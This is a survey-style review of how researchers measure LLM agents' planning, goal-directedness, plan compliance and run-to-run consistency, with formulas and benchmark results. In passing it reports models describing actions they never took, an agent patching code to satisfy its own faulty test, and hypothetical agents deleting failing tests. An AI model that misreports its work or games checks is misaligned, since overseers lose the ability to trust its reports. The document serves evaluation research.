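Moonshot says K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents with 1,500 tool calls. The company also reports that on broad searches, K2.5 was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to a footnote to Kimi's post, the main agent was limited to 15 steps and each subagent to 100 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. With only 15 steps, the main agent has little choice but to delegate. The results are therefore evidence that K2.5 can delegate well when delegating helps, but they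 don't show how readily it delegates when it could easily do the job alone.

Less is known about how much training contributes to delegation in other developers' agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one industrial system, K2.5, whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes subagents that users can customize, and OpenAI describes parallel work in Codex. The survey treats both as evidence of what the harness offers, not of how the companies trained the models.

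### How much of their ability models use

An agent can divide a goal sensibly and still do the parts carelessly. Everitt and colleagues set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal," and calculate it as follows:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and R_capable is the best average score that the model's abilities would allow. Suppose a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average. If a model measures well enough to build a 17.8 cm tower but actually builds one of 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.1 − 15) / (17.8 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

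The hard part is finding R_capable. The researchers did this by testing the parts of each job separately:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Use known heights to name the most even split into two towers | Thinking of splits, evaluating them, picking the best |
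| Plan and Execute | Use known heights to choose a split and build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose a split and build it | All five |

For the first task, the researchers measured a model's errors when it only had to estimate block heights. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the height of the tower they made. R_capable was the average height over 10,000 simulations. The building tasks were harder because each action had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including a passage from Wikipedia.

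Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed of the eight models. Those two scored very high on Plan and Execute, even though no model did the task perfectly. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to them in overall goal-directedness. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower. The ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Only two of the models were from Anthropic, with three each from Google and OpenAI, so these results compare particular models rather than families.

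All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, took only one reading per block in the larger task. The researchers ruled out the longer context as the cause. They also found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task, so the main weakness was how thoroughly they gathered information, not how they divided the work. Everitt and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models failed to gather information by asking the user clarifying questions.

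Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

A low score may also arise because developers trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. The researchers acknowledge that their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. They also had to hint that a first guess at a split might not be the best one, so scores on the three tasks that involve choosing a split reflect some help with planning.

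The eight models are also older than GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models that Szeider tested, so the ranking doesn't show how current models would rank. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and the newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from that February. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The method is still useful because a tester can apply it to any job that splits into parts.

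### Whether agents keep to a plan

For 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models, Liu and colleagues used a more graded score than the all-or-nothing test of Oota and colleagues. Their default was the standard plan of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Plan compliance combines three fractions:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur in the run, and POC is the share that first occur in the right order. PPF falls when the agent adds phases of its own, so one extra phase on top of a four-phase plan gives a PPF of 4/5.

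The score is quite lenient. The failed run in which SWE-agent tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code included all four phases, three of them in order, so its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. The run that never tested anything still gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63. Both would fail the stricter test, which is one reason the two studies' figures are not comparable.

The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan, but it left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

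The link between compliance and success was statistically clear only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant than its successful ones, probably because it followed the full plan only on hard bugs.

Liu and colleagues then changed the plan. When they removed the instruction to reproduce the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced it anyway. When they moved reproduction to after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. The agents' behavior evidently depends on habits from training as well as the prompt, so an agent that seems to follow a plan may simply be working the way it was trained to.

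An incomplete plan generally did more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results make this effect look larger than it is because they include failures to operate the harness, which are weak evidence about planning. Without the reproduction phase, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs.

Even a complete plan can make an agent perform worse. Depending on the model, there were 4 to 16 bugs that the agent fixed without a plan but consistently failed to fix with the standard one. In the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, the plan led the model to write a test to reproduce the bug, the test was wrong, and the agent kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen some of these fixes in training.

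On average, compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that are less likely to be in models' training data. That comparison used only 31 problems.

Developers also give agents standing instructions in files stored with the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against changes that three coding agents made to public projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never. Knowing which instructions an agent ignores is therefore more useful to an operator than knowing the average. These files are not plans, and a finished code change usually doesn't show the order in which the agent worked.

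### Stated plans as evidence

Oderinwale tested whether an agent's description of its plan helps predict if the run will succeed. The test matched each of 289 runs with the run whose description was most similar and predicted the same outcome for both. The accuracy measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and R is the share of actual positives that the predictions catch. Plan descriptions scored 0.155, which is no better than chance, since matching runs at random scored between 0.13 and 0.24. Matching by patterns in the recorded actions scored 0.347, which is better than chance but still not a strong prediction.

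An agent can follow a plan exactly and still fail, so this result doesn't show that the agents ignored their plans. The low rates of faithful runs that Oota and colleagues found are more direct evidence on whether agents follow their plans. Together, the two results mean that a sensible-looking plan is weak evidence that the agent will follow it or succeed.

Accounts that mention everything an agent did can still be misleading. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mentioned every kind of action they took, but they also described actions they had not taken. The Claude models left more out with each generation, with coverage falling from 0.857 for Claude 3 to 0.750 for Claude 4, the newest Claude model whose accounts Oderinwale analyzed. The precision of their accounts fell from 0.857 for Claude 3.5 to 0.625 for Claude 3.7, about the same as for shuffled accounts. Many of these scores are simple fractions, such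 as 6/7 and 3/4, which suggests they rest on a handful of action types. Small differences between models may therefore mean little.

The thought a model writes just before an action is more reliable. Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found that thoughts and actions disagreed in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps across three coding agents. But if mismatches were independent, the chance of a 40-step run containing none would be 82% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. Mismatches also correlated strongly with failure, so a supervisor has good reason to look closely at any step that contains one.

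## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

One trajectory shows how an agent worked on one occasion. To find out whether it usually works that way, a tester has to give the same configuration the same task several times and measure how similar the trajectories are, which researchers call consistency. This measurement is also the baseline for comparing model families.

A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that an agent can be consistent by succeeding every time or by failing every time.

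### Setting up the runs

The procedure has five steps: fix the configuration, reset the environment, repeat the task, encode each trajectory, and compare the results.

The tester fixes the configuration by recording every part of it, including the exact model version, and changing nothing between runs. This is difficult with a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can update it at any time. A setting may also not work as expected. For *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and at first got identical actions in more than 99% of runs, which would have made it look like the most consistent model in the study. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the tester also lowered top-p, a setting that limits the model to its most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, Gemini followed an average of 3.2 different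 sequences of actions in ten runs.

Resetting the environment means undoing everything the previous run could have changed, usually including the agent's notes. If one run fixes the calendar bug and the next starts from the repaired code, the second agent has a different task. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Mehta gave coding agents an isolated container with a fresh copy of the project. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan simulated ten tools, such as a calendar and an inbox, that always return the same result for the same request. Any difference between runs then has to come from the model. But real websites and databases change, so an agent that depends on them may vary more than the simulation suggests.

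The tester then repeats the task, usually five or ten times in the studies here. The tester should keep the runs that crash or hit the step limit, because discarding them can make the agent look more consistent than it is.

Encoding turns each trajectory into something short enough to compare. The simplest code is the list of tools the agent called, in order. If the only tool is a command line, as in mini-swe-agent, every step would have the same name, so the tester has to sort the commands into categories. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) used four: searching for files, viewing them, editing them and running tests. Broad categories make runs look more alike, as they did in Szeider's task-free experiment, so a consistency score is hard to interpret without a description of the encoding.

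### Four measures

Suppose a tester gives an agent the calendar bug three times and records these tool calls:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | search | read | edit | test |
| B | search | read | edit | test |
| C | search | edit | test | test |

The **number of distinct sequences** in the three runs is two. This count is easy to understand, but a run that differs from another by one step raises it as much as a run that shares no steps with the others. The count also tends to rise with the number of runs, so counts from five runs and ten runs are not comparable.

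The **first point of divergence** is the first step at which two runs differ. Runs A and B never differ, but run C differs from both at step 2, where it edits the code without reading it.

**Tool sequence similarity.** This measure uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other. For two runs x and y,

similarity(x, y) = 1 − d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

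where d is the edit distance and |x| is the number of steps in x. To turn run A into run C, the tester can delete "read" and add a "test" at the end. That is two changes, and each run has four steps, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Runs B and C also score 0.5, and runs A and B score 1. The overall score is the average over all pairs, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67.

**Argument consistency.** An argument is a detail that the agent supplies with a tool call, such as the words to search for or the file to open. For each step, this measure divides the number of details that two runs share by the number of different details they use between them. Say that runs A and C both search the folder "src" for "midnight", while run B searches the same folder for "start date". Runs A and B share one detail, the folder, out of three, so they score 1/3 for that step. Say also that they open the same file,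 edit it in different ways, and that all three runs finish with the same test:

| Pair | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The twelve values average 0.50. The score between runs A and B is only 0.67, even though they used the same tools in the same order.

The zeros show a weakness of this measure. Run C made its edit one step earlier than run A, so the measure compares C's edit with A's reading and gives a zero, even though the two edits may be identical. Yagubyan acknowledges that the score mixes differences in order with differences in detail.

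### How much agents vary

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, for a total of 1,140 runs at a temperature of 1.0. Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
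|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Only Llama, from Meta, stands out clearly in tool order. The other five are too close to rank reliably from 19 tasks. The models did not differ significantly in argument consistency.

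Agents varied more on the four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow," probably because a vague request leaves more of the plan to the model. Tool sequence similarity was 0.79 on these tasks, compared with 0.89 on the others, and argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72.

Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions improve consistency more than changing the model does. The evidence is weak because the study reports the two effects on different scales. When both are converted to the same scale, the vagueness of the instructions accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments, about as much as the choice of model. It accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in tool order, compared with 15% for the choice of model.

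About 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that an operator could catch most inconsistent runs by checking only the first two tool calls. But the easy tasks averaged only 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so there were few later steps in which runs could first differ. This shortcut may not be reliable for a coding agent that takes fifty steps.

Mehta used longer runs, though they still averaged only four or five steps. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agents ran in a ReAct loop with tools for searching titles, retrieving a text and giving the answer. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences, GPT-5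 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

Repeated runs also diverged earlier for some models than for others. Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude's and GPT-5's. Mehta attributes much of the divergence to the first search, since a different query returns different documents and the agent's next step depends on them.

Mehta then tested whether the order of the models would hold on SWE-bench Verified, with 50 coding tasks and five runs per model on each. The measure here was the coefficient of variation of the number of steps:

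CV = standard deviation / mean

It was 17.7% for Claude, 30.3% for GPT-5, 46.8% for Gemini and 68.9% for Llama. The models ranked in the same order on HotpotQA. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a chance match is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that some of the difference comes from the models rather than from one type of task.

The match is narrower than it sounds, however, because the coding comparison counts only steps. Two runs of ten steps each have a CV of zero even if they have no step in common. In *Confident and Wrong*, which lists newer Gemini and Llama models, Mehta also compared the commands the agents ran and the patches they submitted:

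| Model | Variation in number of steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Claude's runs were the most consistent in length, but its patches varied more than any other model's. Gemini ranked third for consistency in length and first on the other two measures, partly because it tended to get stuck repeating the same commands. Across all combinations of model and task, variation in length was almost uncorrelated with the other two measures, so any comparison of the models' consistency needs to specify what is being measured.

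All of these models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Badertdinov and Golubev compared. The numbers show how to measure consistency and how large the differences can be, but they are not a guide to how consistent current models are.

### Agreement and correctness

Agents tend to be more accurate on questions where they behave consistently across runs. On HotpotQA, Mehta found that the models were correct 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 41% to 65% on questions where they followed four or more.

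Some of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variation. To account for difficulty, Mehta grouped the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 percentage points for GPT-5, Llama and Gemini, and it disappeared for Claude, which got nearly all of them right.

Yagubyan reports a similar link between consistent tool use and success. Combinations of model and task with a tool sequence similarity of at least 0.90 across runs had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Differences in the arguments passed to tools had no clear relation to success, and many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But part of the link between tool order and success comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it used every required tool. A run that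 left one out therefore lowered both the similarity and the success rate.

An agent can also make the same mistake every time. Mehta counted an error as consistent if the agent followed at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. By this definition, 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's.

On questions where Claude was consistent across runs, its most common answer was wrong 13% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama. But Claude was consistent on 155 of the 200 questions and Llama on only 61, so a larger share of Claude's errors were consistent. An operator who reviews only the questions on which an agent's answers vary would therefore miss most of Claude's errors but see most of Llama's.

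The 61% figure may be somewhat too high. One person checked the consistent errors on the hardest questions and judged that about 30% were correct answers worded differently, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne."

Repeated errors also limit what an operator gains from extra runs. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed helped Claude, GPT-5 and Llama much more, raising their accuracy on the questions they answered to 87% or 88%, but it left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The same rule improved Gemini's accuracy by only about one point.

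Repeated errors were common in coding as well. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed the tests. The same happened with Llama 4 Maverick on 33 tasks, Claude on 7 and Gemini on 4. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta argues that the agent misreads the bug report the same way each time, citing the textual similarity of GPT-5's failed patches, which was 0.27 for patches from the same task and 0.01 for patches from different tasks.

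That comparison is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same code. GPT-5's patches across all tasks, including the successful ones, had an average similarity of 0.29. If Mehta used the same measure for both figures, the failed patches were no more alike than usual. Whether or not this explanation is right, five runs can all finish with a patch and all be wrong, which is the finding that matters to an operator.

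### Temperature zero

Repeated runs can diverge even at a temperature of zero, because servers process many requests together and divide the calculations in different ways, which causes rounding differences. Abichandani and colleagues add that tools may return different results from one run to the next, in which case even a model that picks tokens predictably will act differently.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured variation between repeated runs using 60,000 trajectories. They ran three open models in two harnesses, at temperature zero and at each developer's recommended temperature, ten times per combination on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for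 any of the six model-harness pairs, and sometimes increased it. Ten runs are too few to show that a temperature of zero makes agents more variable, but their results clearly still varied at that setting.

The trajectories diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and 56 at a temperature of zero. For Qwen3-32B itself, the medians were 9 and 32. All four medians fall within about the first 1% of the run.

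Such a small difference can decide the outcome. In one case, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a Python framework for building websites, handles pages of results. In two runs at temperature zero, its first 93 tokens were the same. The first run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code." In the first run, the model assumed it knew the right file and searched only there. It later inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the problem.

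Bjarnason and colleagues selected this example, and many other early differences must matter less. Comparing runs by their first differing token is very strict, because a single synonym makes two runs count as different. Temperature zero looks more effective at making runs consistent when the tester compares actions instead of tokens. Mehta ran 20 HotpotQA questions five times each at several temperatures. At zero, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.0 distinct action sequences per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. At 0.7, the averages were 1.7 for Claude, 2.2 for Gemini, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Llama.

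The coding agents could have been less repeatable because their tasks were longer. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, they have a 95% chance of staying together for five steps but only a 61% chance for fifty.

Temperature zero can also make the agent worse. In the simpler of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to reduce variation may therefore be measuring an agent that nobody would use. Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had to leave reasoning models at their default settings for this reason. In general, a tester should use the same settings as the operator and accept the resulting variation.

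### How many runs a claim needs

The necessary number of runs depends on the claim. Suppose an agent reads the code before editing it in every one of n runs. If it does this with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it every time is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

Szeider ran each model three times, so this lower bound can be no higher than 0.37 for any one model. With six runs, it could reach 0.61.

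The same calculation gives the chance of missing a rare behavior. If an agent deletes a failing test in a share p of its runs, the chance that none of n runs shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs enough runs that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A behavior that occurs in half of all runs requires 5 runs, one that occurs in 10% requires 29, and one that occurs in 1% requires 299. The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish:

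| Runs | If a pattern appears in every run, its true rate is at least | If a behavior never appears, its true rate could still be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Ten runs can show that a pattern is common, but not that an agent always does something, and they are far too few to rule out a rare action that would do serious damage.

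These bounds apply only if the tester decided what to look for before seeing the runs. A tester who searches afterward will almost always find some feature that the runs share. The tester can avoid this by using a few runs to find a pattern and new runs to test it.

When runs only partly agree, the uncertainty is greater. Mehta gives a general bound on the share of runs that produce the most common answer. At the 95% level, the observed share should be within

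ε = √(ln(40) / 2k)

of the true share, where k is the number of runs. This is 0.78 for three runs, which is useless, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. If nine of ten runs agree, for example, the true share could be as low as 0.47. The bound is cautious because it has to cover every level of agreement.

Similarity scores can also look more precise than the number of runs justifies. Ten runs produce 45 pairs, but one unusual run affects nine of them. An estimate of the uncertainty should therefore resample whole runs, not treat the pairs as 45 separate observations. Yagubyan checked the stability of the scores by splitting the runs into halves and found a moderate correlation of 0.66 between them. Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs per task in future studies.

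More runs on the same tasks don't show how an agent behaves on other tasks. Each of Yagubyan's categories has only three or four tasks, so one odd task could shift a category's average considerably, no matter how many times the agents repeated it. Yagubyan suggests at least ten tasks per category. A tester with a limited budget who wants to know how an agent behaves in general will often learn more by adding tasks than by adding runs, as long as each task gets enough runs to measure the variation between them.

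Comparisons of success rates have the same problem. Mehta drew one run per question for each of the four models, ranked the models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of cases, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. Claude was only 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5, and Llama was 1.5 points ahead of Gemini, so the models in each pair could easily switch order. One run per question would be more reliable for ranking models that are further apart in accuracy.

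Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs of a benchmark each agent needs before a difference is detectable. The standard formula gives the same results:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving δ requires four times as many runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in the experiments, each agent needs 2 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point.

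### What the measures miss

Any encoding of the runs will either count some differences that don't matter or miss some that do. Suppose one run reads file X and then file Y before an edit and a test, and another reads Y first. If the encoding includes file names, two of the four steps differ and the similarity is only 0.5. If it includes only tool names, the similarity is 1, but it would also be 1 if the two runs edited completely different files.

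Rabanser and colleagues therefore used two measures of trajectories. One is based on edit distance, like Yagubyan's. The other ignores order and compares how often each run uses each type of action. It starts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

P and Q are the shares of each action in the two runs, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the runs have no actions in common, and the score is 1 minus the divergence. In the calendar example, the actions in run A are split equally among searching, reading, editing and testing. Run C is one quarter searching, one quarter editing and one half testing. Their divergence is 0.16, so they score 0.84, compared with 0.5 for tool sequence similarity.

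Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. The tasks came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They found that agents reliably chose similar types of action across runs but varied much more in the order they took them.

The measures themselves may produce some of that gap. Runs A and C scored 0.84 when order was ignored and 0.5 when it was counted, although they differ mainly in that C never read the code. The measure that ignores order penalizes differences less. A fairer test would shuffle the actions within each run and check how much more alike the real sequences are than the shuffled ones.

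Abichandani and colleagues address a different problem, which is that agents can do the same thing in different words. Their measure uses a language model to judge each pair of actions. A pair scores 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The measure then adds up the scores for the whole run:

U = E[Σ γᵗ · d(a_t, a′_t)]

Here d is the score for the two actions at step t, counting from zero, and E means the average over pairs of runs. The factor γ is less than 1 and gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9, a contradiction at the first step adds 1 to the total, while one at the tenth step adds 0.39. Two runs that search for the same contact in different words would correctly get 0. But the measure compares steps by position, so an agent that takes one extra step early in a run can seem inconsistent from then on. The measure also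 depends on the language model's judgment of which actions are equivalent.

Similarity scores weight every step equally, whatever its consequences. If two fifty-step runs are identical except that one deletes a database where the other reads it, their tool sequence similarity is 0.98. Testers worried about particular actions should count them directly. Variation can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming, where an agent that always gives the same ideas is not much help, and agents that try several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles.

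All the measures so far compare runs of the same task. Banerjee and Raichura instead examine whether an agent approaches different tasks in the same way, which they treat as a separate kind of consistency. They took 9,191 coding runs from public collections and described each one with 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent editing. They then trained a program to predict success from these features, calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and measured how similar these contributions were from run to run. A score near 1 means that the same features mattered in the same way across runs.

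Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 for consistency when it repeated a task and 0.83 across different tasks. An agent based on Llama 405B scored 0.35 on repeated tasks and 0.07 across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can repeat itself on one task without having a general way of working.

Measuring consistency across repeated runs is a sound idea, but the size of the gap between the Claude and GPT models and the Llama agents depends heavily on the method. In a direct comparison of the 12 features, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the advantage of the Claude and GPT models disappeared. The three Llama agents also shared one harness, SWE-agent, which could explain part of their low scores. To claim that a model has a characteristic way of planning, a tester needs repeated runs on many different tasks, and the pattern should be visible in the model's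 actions.

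## Comparing model families on the same tasks

Two models plan differently if their trajectories on the same tasks differ more than each model's trajectories differ between repeated runs. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) profiles three agents, but one solved math problems while the other two repaired software. The math agent spent a larger share of its actions evaluating its work, but this may be only because its tasks and instructions called for checking.

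Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents on the same tasks and measured how much each agent's own runs varied. They used 143,209 runs by 125 configurations of 117 models. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that collects recent bugs from public software projects.

### Sorting the actions

Agents with different tools can make the same change to a file with different commands. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote a parser, a program with fixed rules that sorts every tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. They calculated six measures from the sorted actions:

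- the total number of actions
- the share of actions spent exploring, searching and reading
- the number of changes to files other than tests
- the number of test runs
- how often the agent immediately repeats a command that has just failed
- the number of actions after the last productive one, which is either a change to the code or a passing test

The parser was checked against labels that six language models gave to 500 actions without seeing its answers. A label was accepted only if at least five of the six models agreed. The parser matched the accepted label for the type of action 82.4% of the time. It did worse at telling test files from other files (77.0%) and at identifying the kind of change, such as creating or editing a file (68.8%). The third measure depends on the file type, so it is less reliable than the total number of actions.

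No people labeled the actions, and the six models could all make the same mistakes. Random parser errors would mostly blur the differences between agents. A rule that misreads one model's most common commands more often than another's would be more serious, because it could create a false difference between them.

### Pairs with equal scores

Failed runs tend to look different from successful ones, so a weak model might seem to plan differently from a strong one just because it fails more. To avoid this, Badertdinov and Golubev paired configurations that used the same harness but different models, had at least 50 tasks in common, and had success rates on those tasks within one percentage point of each other. The 60 pairs had a median gap of 0.4 points.

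For each pair of agents and each measure, the study calculated the difference between the two agents on every task. It then drew many random samples of the tasks, allowing repeats, and averaged the differences in each sample. A pair counted as separated on a measure if the middle 95% of those averages were all above zero or all below it.

The baseline applied the same test to a single configuration. For each task, the researchers randomly split four of its five runs into two halves and treated the halves as if they came from different agents. They did this 100 times for each configuration in each pair.

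| Measures on which the two sides separated | Two halves of one configuration | Two models with matching scores |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The first row shows why the baseline is necessary. Each measure gives a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

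1 − 0.94⁶ = 0.31,

which is close to the observed rate. A tester who tries six measures and reports whichever one differs would therefore find a "difference" between an agent and itself almost a third of the time. Requiring three measures to differ nearly eliminates this problem, and 58 of the 60 real pairs still pass.

This is strong evidence that models with the same score usually work in different ways. It is weaker evidence of how large the differences are, since even a small average difference will pass the test with enough tasks and runs. The pairing rule required different models but not different developers, so both models in a pair could come from one family. Badertdinov and Golubev also acknowledge that two agents can have the same overall score while solving different tasks.

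They looked more closely at three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five runs. In one of these, a bug in a library for YouTube Music, the averages were:

| Average per run | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 67.2 | 11.6 |
| Exploring and reading | 25.4 | 4.6 |
| Test runs | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Reviews of its own changes | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Opus took almost six times as many actions as Sol, but both models spent a similar share of them on exploring and reading, about 38% for Opus and 40% for Sol. They differed more in how they checked their work. Although Sol took far fewer actions, it ran nearly as many tests as Opus and reviewed its changes slightly more often.

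The gap in the number of actions is partly due to how much each command does. Sol printed the first 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus limited a search to 20 lines of results and then searched again. An agent that reads a file in ten pieces hasn't necessarily planned ten steps.

The two models' planning differs most clearly in when they stop. On a task from an astronomy library, Opus averaged 8.8 actions after its last change to the code, and Sol averaged 4.4. In the published runs, Opus ran the relevant tests, ran the project's whole test suite, and then checked which files had changed. Sol ran one set of relevant tests and stopped.

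### Recognizing a configuration on unfamiliar code

A difference between models on one set of tasks could disappear on another. If a model has a behavioral signature, a pattern of actions that recurs across tasks and distinguishes it from other models, it should be recognizable on code it hasn't worked on before.

Badertdinov and Golubev tested this by dividing 413 Python projects into two groups. They described each of 111 configurations with eight numbers per group. Four of these covered how often the agent explored, read, edited and tested, and the others included how often it switched between types of action and whether it stopped without a passing test after its last edit. They left out success rates, total numbers of actions and tool names. The similarity of two profiles x and y was the cosine:

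cos(x, y) = Σ x_i·y_i / (√Σ x_i² · √Σ y_i²)

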